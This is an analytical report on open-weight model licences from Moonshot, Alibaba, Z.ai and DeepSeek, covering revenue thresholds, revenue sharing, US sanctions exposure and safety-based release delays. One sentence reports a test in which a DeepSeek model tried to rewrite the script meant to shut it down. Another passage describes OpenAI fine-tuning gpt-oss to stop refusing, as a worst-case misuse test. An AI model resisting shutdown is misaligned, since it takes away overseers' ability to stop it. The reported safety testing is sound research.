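A company needs an agreement only if it or one of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business and the whole group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months. It must then sign one "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose".

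That last phrase goes further than Meta's rule for Muse Spark Open, which applies to companies that sell access to Meta's model. Under Moonshot's wording, even a cloud company that sells access only to other firms' models would need an agreement before it put K3 into its own shopping app. Clause 4 exempts internal use, but only if the company does not make the model's output available to outsiders. Read literally, the exemption does not cover a cloud company that uses K3 to write code for a program it sells. A company of any size with no hosting business can do both without an agreement.

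A start-up that earns 19 million dollars a year, 18 million of it from hosting other models, may sell access to K3 at any price and owes Moonshot nothing. But Moonshot counts revenue over a moving 12-month period, so the start-up must keep checking its total. If it earns 1.6 million dollars a month, or 19.2 million a year, and then 2 million a month for three months, its total for the past 12 months reaches 20.4 million. It then needs an agreement before it can go on selling, because the licence has no grace period. Meta's Llama terms were more lenient on this point, because Meta counted users only once per release.

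The start-up could also cross the revenue threshold if another company bought it. A buyer with 5 million dollars in revenue would bring the group's total to 24 million. The licence does not define "affiliate", but lawyers normally use the word for companies under common control, so a minority investor's revenue probably would not count.

Moonshot counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a cloud company earning billions needs an agreement before it sells its first K3 token. If Moonshot counted only K3 revenue, as MiniMax counts only the revenue of products that use M3, the company could build a sizeable K3 business before needing an agreement. If Moonshot counted only the licence holder's revenue, the company could avoid the requirement by hosting K3 through a new subsidiary with no sales. Group revenue is also easier to check, because large groups publish it, while only the host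 knows what it earns from K3. Moonshot has not explained its choice, but these are the likely reasons.

Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low" and say that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company below the threshold could still afford the hardware, although one commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 argued that none could and that the exemption is therefore worthless. At the lowest rent Thunder Compute lists, an eight-chip B300 machine costs about half a million dollars a year, which a host with 5 million in revenue could pay. The Chinese host SiliconFlow would have been under the limit at its 2025 revenue, and Umans, which has no agreement with Moonshot, is presumably under it too.

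Large clouds can also earn money from K3 by renting out machines on which customers run the model themselves. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, tells customers that they must bring their own K3 weights and licence. Google Cloud published a guide to running K3 on its machines on the day the weights came out, and told customers to review Moonshot's terms first. In Hyperstack's trial, running one copy of K3 cost 64 dollars an hour on spare capacity. Moonshot gets no share of this rent, but few customers have enough work to keep a whole machine busy.

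### The revenue share

Hosts that signed early got technical help as well as permission. Moonshot, like MiniMax, had found after earlier releases that hosts running identical weights scored differently on the same tests. In response, it published a set of tests called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with a public ranking of hosts. It also gives hosts access before a release so they can fix errors.

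In its account of the launch, DigitalOcean reported that its service at first failed 30 of the tests, 26 of them because the company had not built a feature that lets a customer's software offer K3 new tools during a conversation. The service accepted requests that included new tools, ignored the tools and gave no error message, so a customer would have concluded that K3 was bad at using tools.

DigitalOcean thanks Moonshot for its help but gives no financial terms. DigitalOcean's revenue is far above 20 million dollars, so it could not lawfully have sold K3 without an agreement. Umans says the usual arrangement for chosen launch partners, hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten, is a share of revenue.

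Reuters, the main source for the reported figure, wrote in late August that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services. It cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the three American companies declined to comment. The sources also said Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July without disclosing the split.

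The talks still had to settle the revenue split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing is difficult because Moonshot's income would depend on a count that only the host can make. Checking that count could mean inspecting the host's customer records, which a cloud company will be reluctant to allow.

Amazon was the first of the three to offer K3. Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3* reported that the model became generally available on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, on 18 September. etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) treated the launch as the start of revenue sharing between Moonshot and foreign clouds, and added that Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of Moonshot's investors, had reached a similar deal. According to 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, the clouds pay Moonshot based on how much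 customers use the model. None of these reports gives the percentage Amazon agreed to, and Moonshot asked for at most 30%.

Bedrock's customers may also be exempt from the display rule. Clause 4 exempts anyone who uses K3 through a certified partner, and AWS's *Kimi K2.5* page described Bedrock access to that older model as use through a certified partner. If the same holds for K3, an app with 200 million users could use K3 on Bedrock without showing the name "Kimi K3", but would have to show it if its owner ran the downloaded weights.

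### What 30% does to a host

A host that charges 15 dollars per million output tokens and gives Moonshot 30% of that revenue keeps 10.50 dollars. If producing those tokens costs 9 dollars, the revenue share cuts the host's profit from 6 dollars to 1.50, a drop of 75%. To keep its 6-dollar profit, the host would have to charge 21.43 dollars, because Moonshot also takes 30% of any increase. The share also raises the host's break-even price from 9 dollars to 12.86.

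The 9 dollars is invented, but Umans' measurements allow a more realistic estimate. Umans sent K3 requests of 8,192 input tokens, with no stored results to reuse, and had it write 1,000 tokens. The table applies Moonshot's prices of 3 dollars for input and 15 for output, and Thunder Compute's lowest listed B300 rent, 7.10 dollars per chip. Amounts are in dollars per hour, rounded.

| Set-up | Output tokens per second | Sales | Rent | 30% share | Left for the host |
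|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip machine, 16 requests at once | 552 | 79 | 57 | 24 | −2 |
| One eight-chip machine, pushed hard | 907 | 129 | 57 | 39 | 34 |
| Two eight-chip machines, 64 requests at once | 1,163 | 166 | 114 | 50 | 2 |

Umans used the two-machine arrangement for its paying customers, with one machine processing the requests and the other generating the answers. The arrangement would leave $52 an hour for staff, other costs and profit if there were no revenue share, but almost nothing after a 30% share.

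The estimate assumes that the machines are always busy, which overstates the host's profit. But it also leaves out revenue from cached input, which takes little computing, and large clouds pay less for chips than the rental price. A big cloud company could therefore accept a 30% share where a small one that rents its chips could not. The 20-million-dollar exemption helps small hosts, which a revenue share would hurt most.

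The revenue share is worth nearly as much to Moonshot as selling access to K3 directly. If Moonshot rented the two machines itself at the same price, it would keep 52 dollars an hour. A host that pays 30% gives it 50 dollars an hour, and Moonshot needs no machines. Moonshot probably runs K3 more cheaply than these figures suggest, so it would still earn more from its own customers, but it does not have enough chips to serve them all. Moonshot earns far more if the customers it cannot serve use K3 through Amazon than if they go to a rival developer. DeepSeek has no such income from V4-Pro.

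### The prices of the first hosts

On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. Some Hugging Face users blamed the licence for the matching prices, reasoning that sellers who need Moonshot's permission will not compete hard on price.

A revenue share creates a price floor, which supports that suspicion. However, Umans pays Moonshot nothing and also charges 15 dollars for output and 0.30 for cached input. The table suggests a simpler reason, which is that hosts have little room for a discount. At Moonshot's prices and with moderate use, a host that rents its chips earns only 22 dollars an hour above the rent, even with no share to pay. K3 was also scarce in its first weeks, so sellers had no need to undercut each other.

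Hosts of V4-Pro also charge close to DeepSeek's peak price, though they don't need permission to host the model. Uniform prices on the first day are therefore weak evidence of the licence's effect. That effect will be easier to test when chips get cheaper or K3 gets easier to run. If the clause matters, hosts that pay a share of revenue will cut their prices by less than hosts that don't.

### A contract as a target for regulators

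Webster and Xu argue that the agreements that bring Moonshot money also expose it to American law. Webster studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, and Xu runs an investment firm, Interconnected Capital. Before K3, they argue, a host could download the weights, run them and sell tokens without dealing with the developer.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, doubts that courts would let the government forbid this. In Webster and Xu's summary of his view, a court might treat the download as a transfer of "information", which is exempt, rather than a "service", which the government can control. The exemption comes from a 1988 amendment to the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. The amendment stops the president from using that law to block imports of information or informational materials. Whether a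 weights file counts is an open question, because it is published like a book but used to run a model.

A host that signs an agreement with Moonshot and pays it every month is in a weaker position. Webster and Xu name two tools the government could use. One is a little-used Commerce Department rule on information and communications technology, which lets officials block "transactions" with companies linked to a "foreign adversary" on national-security grounds. The other is a sanctions list of companies that Americans may not do business with, and a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot is plainly business.

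In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Moonshot might go on a trade blacklist, after officials accused it of copying from an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies. The effect would depend on the list. Treasury's main sanctions list would stop Amazon from paying Moonshot. The Commerce Department's best-known list, the Entity List, would not do so by itself, because it restricts what American companies may export to a firm.

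In that case, a large American host would have no lawful way to sell K3, because paying Moonshot would break the sanctions and selling without an agreement would break the licence. Under the K2 licence, the same host could have kept selling the model without any contact with Moonshot, if Harrell's reading held up in court. So could a host of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. K3's smaller hosts would also be better placed than Amazon, since they have no contract to cancel.

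Webster and Xu's contrast is less clear under the Commerce rule than under sanctions. The rule defines a transaction to include the "use" of a foreign technology, so officials could try to apply it to a host that had only downloaded the weights. That host could still argue in court that the information exemption applies, but Amazon would find it much harder to describe a revenue-sharing deal as a mere exchange of information.

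Contracts can also protect Moonshot, because they give American companies a stake in its survival. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that revenue sharing turns cloud vendors from buyers into stable business partners. A sanctions order would now cost Amazon income and leave its customers without a model they had built on. The newspaper has an interest in presenting the deal this way, but Amazon launched K3 two months after Bessent's threat, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable.

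## Alibaba's Qwen: open small models, restricted flagships

Sixteen days after Moonshot published Kimi K3, Alibaba published its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, under a licence with much the same hosting clause. Alibaba invests in Moonshot and competes with it, and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. It has released some Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and others under custom licences of varying strictness, and has never released the weights of the rest. Small models have the freest terms, though Alibaba has changed the size cutoff several times.

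### From a user limit to Apache 2.0

Alibaba launched its first language model, Tongyi Qianwen, as a closed product in April 2023. That August it published the weights of a small related model, Qwen-7B. The Decoder reported that this was the first such release by a major Chinese technology company. In the press release, reposted by Thailand4, Alibaba Cloud's technology chief Jingren Zhou said the aim was to let more developers and smaller firms benefit from generative AI.

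Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* let businesses use Qwen-7B for free unless they had a product with more than 100 million monthly users, in which case they had to request a licence from Alibaba Cloud. Meta had set a limit of 700 million for Llama 2 two weeks earlier. Meta counted users at a fixed date, but Alibaba set no date, so a company had to apply whenever its product grew past the limit.

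In 2024 Alibaba began to set licence terms by model size. According to a reply to migtissera's *Licence?*, a question on a Qwen download page, models below 72 billion parameters had Apache 2.0 licences and the 72-billion ones kept the old agreement. Alibaba later rewrote that agreement, but Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* still has the 100-million-user rule. Alibaba then released larger models under Apache 2.0, one with 235 billion parameters in 2025 and one with 397 billion in February 2026.

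Downloads of Qwen models also grew. Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations*, a repost of a company statement from September 2025, reports 600 million downloads and more than 170,000 derived models. By August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derived models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). These are the company's own totals and may not cover the same models. Still, much of the growth came while Alibaba was keeping its best models closed, so most downloaders probably wanted the smaller ones.

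### Closing the Plus, Omni and Wan models

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, a model with over a trillion parameters, without releasing its weights. However, the Max line had never been open. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* reports that Alibaba did not plan to publish the weights of any Max model until August 2026.

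The bigger change came in spring 2026, when Alibaba closed model lines that had been open. On 16 February Alibaba (2026) announced that it was opening the 397-billion-parameter model, which it also called Qwen3.5-Plus. About seven weeks later it launched Qwen3.6-Plus through its API only. In the same three-day period it launched Qwen3.5-Omni, which works with speech and images as well as text, and an upgraded image generator, both without weights. The previous Omni model and the first Qwen image generator had come out under Apache 2.0. Alibaba then kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed too, while publishing the weights of new models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

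Alibaba did the same with its Wan video models. It released Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then sold versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as a service. Over 100 developers backed a GitHub request asking whether Alibaba would publish the weights of 2.5. Alibaba had not published them by April 2026, and hobbyists were still building on the older versions.

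Jordamøn attributes the closures to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year. This is plausible because customers of a closed model have to buy from Alibaba or one of its partners.

### The partial return of August 2026

In July, while Moonshot was still the only seller of K3, Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen3.8-Max at a tenth of the normal price and promised the weights "soon". The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba wanted to disrupt K3's momentum. The full launch followed on 3 August, at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 6 dollars per million output tokens for customers outside China (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Alibaba released the weights on 12 August, nine days after the launch, according to the Qwen team's release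 log. By then, paying users of the preview had been using the model for at least sixteen days.

The published model has fewer features than the version Alibaba sells under the same name. The Qwen download page describes the published model as text-only, and users cannot switch off the long reasoning it writes before each answer. Alibaba's paid version also reads images, can answer without the reasoning and has built-in tools, and the page recommends the paid service for easier use. A host that signs an agreement with Alibaba therefore still sells a lesser product than Alibaba does, which makes it harder for the model to become a commodity. Oddly, the free Qwen3.8-27B, published two days later, can read images.

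### The licence on Qwen3.8-Max

Most of the licence resembles the MIT licence, and it has the same naming requirement for very large products as Moonshot's. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) notes that the Qwen licence has no geographic limits.

According to 周一笑, a company needs a separate licence if it or an affiliate sells either model access or an "AI work assistant" and the whole group's revenue exceeds 50 million dollars in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt.

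Before the release, two people familiar with Alibaba's plans told Reuters that the company would ask major users for a share of their revenue. Alibaba had not settled on a rate, according to NDTV's *Alibaba To Charge Big Users Of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*. The company had previously charged for models on its own cloud but let customers run most of its open models elsewhere for free.

Moonshot has no clause on work assistants. Alibaba's definition covers independent products designed mainly for "AI-assisted coding or office productivity", and it names two of Alibaba's own as examples, the coding tool Qoder and the office tool QwenWork. The full wording is in the licence of a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, posted on its Qwen download page. It leaves out three kinds of product:

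- tools with a single purpose, such as translation;
- assistants for other fields, such as shopping or maps;
- assistants that are only a feature of a product with a different main purpose.

Alibaba's examples of assistants for other fields are also its own products, from its shopping site Taobao and map service AMap. It evidently doesn't mind outsiders using Qwen to compete with those. 周一笑 reads the clause as a warning against using Alibaba's best weights to build a direct rival to Qoder without paying.

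HashiCorp's licence for Terraform is stricter in that it bars competing products outright for four years, while Alibaba invites their makers to negotiate. But the Flash-Next clause, like Moonshot's, also covers a competitor's unrelated products. For example, a firm that sells a coding assistant built on Anthropic's Claude would have to ask Alibaba before using Flash-Next in a computer game.

The definition's limits are also unclear. If a firm adds Qwen to its word processor, the assistant is only a feature, but the exclusion for features may not apply because a word processor's main purpose is office productivity. The firm could argue that its assistant isn't an "independent" product, but a careful lawyer would write to Alibaba first.

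### Stricter terms for a smaller model

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out on 26 August as an early test of the design for Qwen4. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than Qwen3.8-Max. Its licence is stricter, however, because Alibaba dropped the 50-million-dollar revenue threshold, so every host and every maker of a work assistant needs permission. A small host such as SiliconFlow could sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without permission but would need it for Flash-Next.

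The table compares the three Qwen3.8 releases with Kimi K3. The translation company has no other AI business, and the coding company does not sell access to models.

| User | Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host with $5 million in yearly revenue | Free | Free | Permission | Free |
| Host with $30 million | Free | Free | Permission | Permission |
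| Maker of a coding assistant with $60 million | Free | Permission | Permission | Free |
| Translation company with $60 million | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Large cloud company that hosts models | Free | Permission | Permission | Permission |

Users on the Flash-Next page asked why it was not released under Apache 2.0, when a model three times its size had been in February. In December Alibaba published a small model with the new Qwen4 design under Apache 2.0, so it may not have been protecting the design. Perhaps a strong model that is cheap to run threatens Alibaba's own sales more than a huge one does, because small hosts can afford to offer it.

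### Do free models bring in cloud customers?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that free and paid models complement each other, because developers who run a small Qwen model on their own machines need cloud computing once they launch a product. According to eWeek, developers start with the free Qwen3.8-27B, need the larger model as they grow, and then reach the 50-million-dollar threshold, where "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll".

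That last step is wrong for most companies, because the threshold applies only to those that sell access to models or work assistants. A hotel chain with billions in revenue could run Qwen3.8-Max on its own booking site without paying Alibaba. 周一笑 compares such licences to that of Unreal Engine, which is free for game developers until a game's revenue passes a set level. Unreal's owner charges for any game that passes that level, whereas Alibaba's clause is aimed at competitors.

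The earlier steps are more believable, and some figures fit them. When Jordamøn wrote in April 2026, Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud products had grown by more than 100% year on year for nine quarters in a row. More than a million companies and individuals had used Qwen on Alibaba's own AI platform by September 2025. Alibaba also steers users of the free models towards paid ones, and its cloud documentation promotes the commercial versions as having "the latest capabilities and improvements".

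None of this shows how many paying customers started with a free model. Demand for AI computing was also growing quickly at other cloud companies, including some that gave away no important models. Because the weights run anywhere, a start-up in California that builds on Qwen may well rent its machines from Amazon. The best evidence that free models bring in customers is that Alibaba, which can see its customers' histories, has kept publishing small models through every change of policy towards the large ones. This suggests it finds them worthwhile, though the benefit could be reputation or recruitment as much as cloud sales.

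In August, 周一笑 found no sign that the new licence clauses had produced significant revenue for any Chinese developer, and concluded that the clauses mainly force large platforms to negotiate.

### Building on a family whose next version may be closed

Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen. Nobody can take back the rights to models already released under Apache 2.0, so The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) overstates the danger for those models when it warns that anyone who builds on Qwen "inherits whatever the licence eventually becomes". The risk is that the next version will be closed or have terms Thomson Reuters can't accept. The company can keep its old model, but rivals will improve on it, and moving to another family means repeating the fine-tuning and testing.

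This has already happened to developers who built on Wan 2.2 or the earlier Omni model, and to users of mid-sized Qwen models. In Qwen's release log, no Apache-licensed model published after February 2026 has more than 35 billion parameters. A company that adapted the 397-billion-parameter model could move up to Qwen3.8-Max, which is six times as large and has a custom licence, or down to a much smaller model.

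On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max for paying customers only, so the release of Qwen3.8-Max did not start a new policy. Qwen4-Max is not open-weight, although Alibaba promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes new safety measures, including the removal of training data that would have improved the model's hacking skills. Worries about misuse may therefore have contributed to the decision to withhold the weights, but Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed long before it took these measures.

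Keeping the weights closed has not let Alibaba raise its price. Qwen4-Max costs 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, the new model activates 25% fewer parameters for each token, so the lower price may reflect lower running costs. Customers can't get Qwen4-Max elsewhere, but they can switch to DeepSeek if it is too expensive.

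Alibaba says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". After several Qwen executives resigned in early 2026, it also said it would keep its focus on open source, according to Wikiwand. So far it has kept its word. On 4 December, 18 days after launching Qwen4-Max, it released Qwen4-35B-A3B, an Apache 2.0-licensed model that accepts text, images and video and can run on local machines (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Developers can reasonably expect another model of about that size, but they have no such assurance about larger ones, and "developer-friendly" is vague enough for Alibaba to lower the size limit again.

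## Delays and conditions on safety grounds: OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek

OpenAI gave safety as the reason for postponing its gpt-oss models in July 2025, whereas safety was at most one of Alibaba's reasons for withholding Qwen4-Max. Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days in August 2026, then published them under a licence that requires the largest hosts to pass a security review. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted rules that allow it to sell access to a model online without ever publishing its weights.

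### OpenAI's test before gpt-oss

OpenAI had delayed releasing weights on safety grounds once before. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. It then published no language model weights for more than five years.

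In early 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in an online discussion quoted by Willison that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. In June he moved the date to later in the summer without mentioning safety, saying the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*.

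The second delay, in July, came days before the planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman wanted more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". OpenAI's Aidan Clark explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated", since OpenAI could not withdraw the model after publishing it. The delay lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

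OpenAI described its main test in a paper released with the models. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss themselves. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

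The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had been selling since April. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, or remove an obstacle to large-scale hacking. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

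This was a more demanding test than asking the finished chatbot for dangerous advice, because it measured what an attacker could do by training the model further. But the result depends on how well OpenAI's researchers did that training, and people who download the model can use better methods as they appear. The test also did not cover newer and stronger models.

OpenAI earned nothing from gpt-oss while it ran the tests, because it was not selling the model. It gave up little by publishing, since it launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that OpenAI was keeping its most valuable technology to itself. The company released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and, in a short usage policy, asked users to obey the law. Nearly all its precautions therefore came before publication.

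### Z.ai's eleven-day delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved it only by further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai meant to improve the model at finding flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them.

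The model card's scores show the difference between those skills:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

Z.ai adjusted the six hours in the last row for each model's speed, rather than using clock time, so that the open models could write about the same amount of text.

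Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that the weights came out on 25 August, three days early. The delay was the same length as Moonshot's with Kimi K3, and Z.ai also sold access to its model throughout, at 4.40 dollars per million output tokens. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the dates whether a developer is using a delay to test a model or to be its only seller.

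On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 security flaws in 269 software projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai found them with Chinese security teams, and some were in the Linux kernel. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives their average age as 26.6 years and dates the oldest to 1981. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high-severity, while SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 as medium to high.

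Z.ai used the ledger to argue that open models help defenders, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But eleven days is little time for repairs, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If Z.ai had reported a flaw on 14 August, the software's maker would customarily have had until 12 November to fix it, but anyone could have used GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaw from 25 August.

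OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting policy of letting only registered organisations use their models that are best at hacking. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint test of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes in July. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on a target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average with their safeguards off. This is reassuring about K3, but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark a month later.

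### The licence on GLM-5.3

The security review applies to the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, but not to GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, according to its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page also mentions the MIT licence, but puts copies downloaded from NVIDIA under NVIDIA's own agreement. GLM-5.2 and earlier models also had the MIT licence, according to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

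The GLM-5.3 licence repeats the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition for hosts, which it defines much as Moonshot does, with the same exclusions. If a host and its affiliates together earn more than 10 billion dollars in any 12 consecutive months, the host "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. Z.ai may set any reasonable scope and method for the review.

The threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent are all above it, while specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI are far below. The condition affects few companies, but as noze points out, the licence is not open source because the condition depends on the developer's approval.

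Brand and Lambert found an uncertainty that could affect smaller firms. The English text does not define "affiliates", and the Chinese text uses 关联方, a term with a meaning in Chinese law. Chinese accounting rules apply it to an investor with significant influence over a company, even without control. A host with modest sales and a large minority investor such as Tencent might therefore need a review under the Chinese text but not under the usual English reading.

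### Security review or toll?

Z.ai's stated purpose is plausible. A large cloud company can offer a model with strong hacking capabilities to millions of customers within a day. It can also watch for abuse, and a review could check that it does.

But the clause exempts the hosts that need checking most. Amazon and Microsoft have large security teams and reputations to protect, while a host with ten employees may have neither. A criminal would choose the small host or run the model without one. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters, so it fits easily in one rented machine with eight B300 chips. By 2 September, people had downloaded one set of compressed versions 74,544 times. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people would modify or use the published model.

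The form of Z.ai's clause suggests a commercial purpose, because Moonshot and Alibaba wrote similar conditions to get a share of hosts' revenue. A developer that decides when a cloud company has passed a security review can also delay a competitor or trade approval for better terms. However, the clause would be a poor way to raise money, because it exempts almost all the hosts that Moonshot charges. Z.ai would also struggle to defend a demand for payment as a reasonable part of the review.

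The review could also deter American cloud providers from hosting GLM-5.3. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in January 2025. To pass the review, Amazon might have to show a listed Chinese company how it protects its service. Amazon's lawyers could well advise against that, and customers who wanted GLM-5.3 would then go to Z.ai or a smaller host.

The clause most likely gives Z.ai a say over the few companies large enough to take its customers, though Z.ai's concern about hacking may also be sincere. The clause is a weak safeguard either way, because anyone below the threshold can run the same weights without a review.

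### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek had a poor record on safety testing before it published its policy. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the accompanying documents mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Such omissions were common in China, where only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading developers (about 31) came with published safety results, according to an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis that the Bulgarian news site Actualno cites.

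DeepSeek published the new 12-page policy on 3 December 2026. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each model, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer it online and whether to publish the weights under its usual MIT licence.

DeepSeek will test every model without its online filters before it publishes the weights, because those filters do not work on downloaded copies. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported on a test in which a DeepSeek model could rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried to do so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

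DeepSeek rates a model in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models. The table combines the accounts in ChinaTechNews and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. A red-line analysis examines how close the model comes to a "red line", a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedures |
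| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, possibly a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A high rating in one area is enough to hold back the weights, even if the model is weak in the other three. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not decide its tier.

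### One model's route through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, here called Larch, and gives it one test in each area with the filters off. The scores are invented:

| Risk area | Larch | Strongest downloadable model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 81 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 45 | 50 | 75 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 62 | 60 | 72 | L2 |
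| Loss of control | 38 | 41 | 55 | L1 |

On average, Larch scores slightly higher than the best downloadable model and far lower than the closed model, but its hacking score puts it under the strictest rules.

DeepSeek first carries out a red-line analysis of its online service, taking into account that it can filter requests and close accounts. It concludes that the risk is acceptable and starts selling access.

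Releasing the weights requires a separate decision. For example, DeepSeek's red line for hacking might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The evaluators, who must work independently of the team that manages releases, would let the unfiltered model try 50 times. If it never got past the first stages, they could argue that the model is far enough below the red line. The ethics committee would then have to approve the release, including the L2 rating for manipulation. If the committee approved, DeepSeek would publish the weights with a statement on the risks it evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model.

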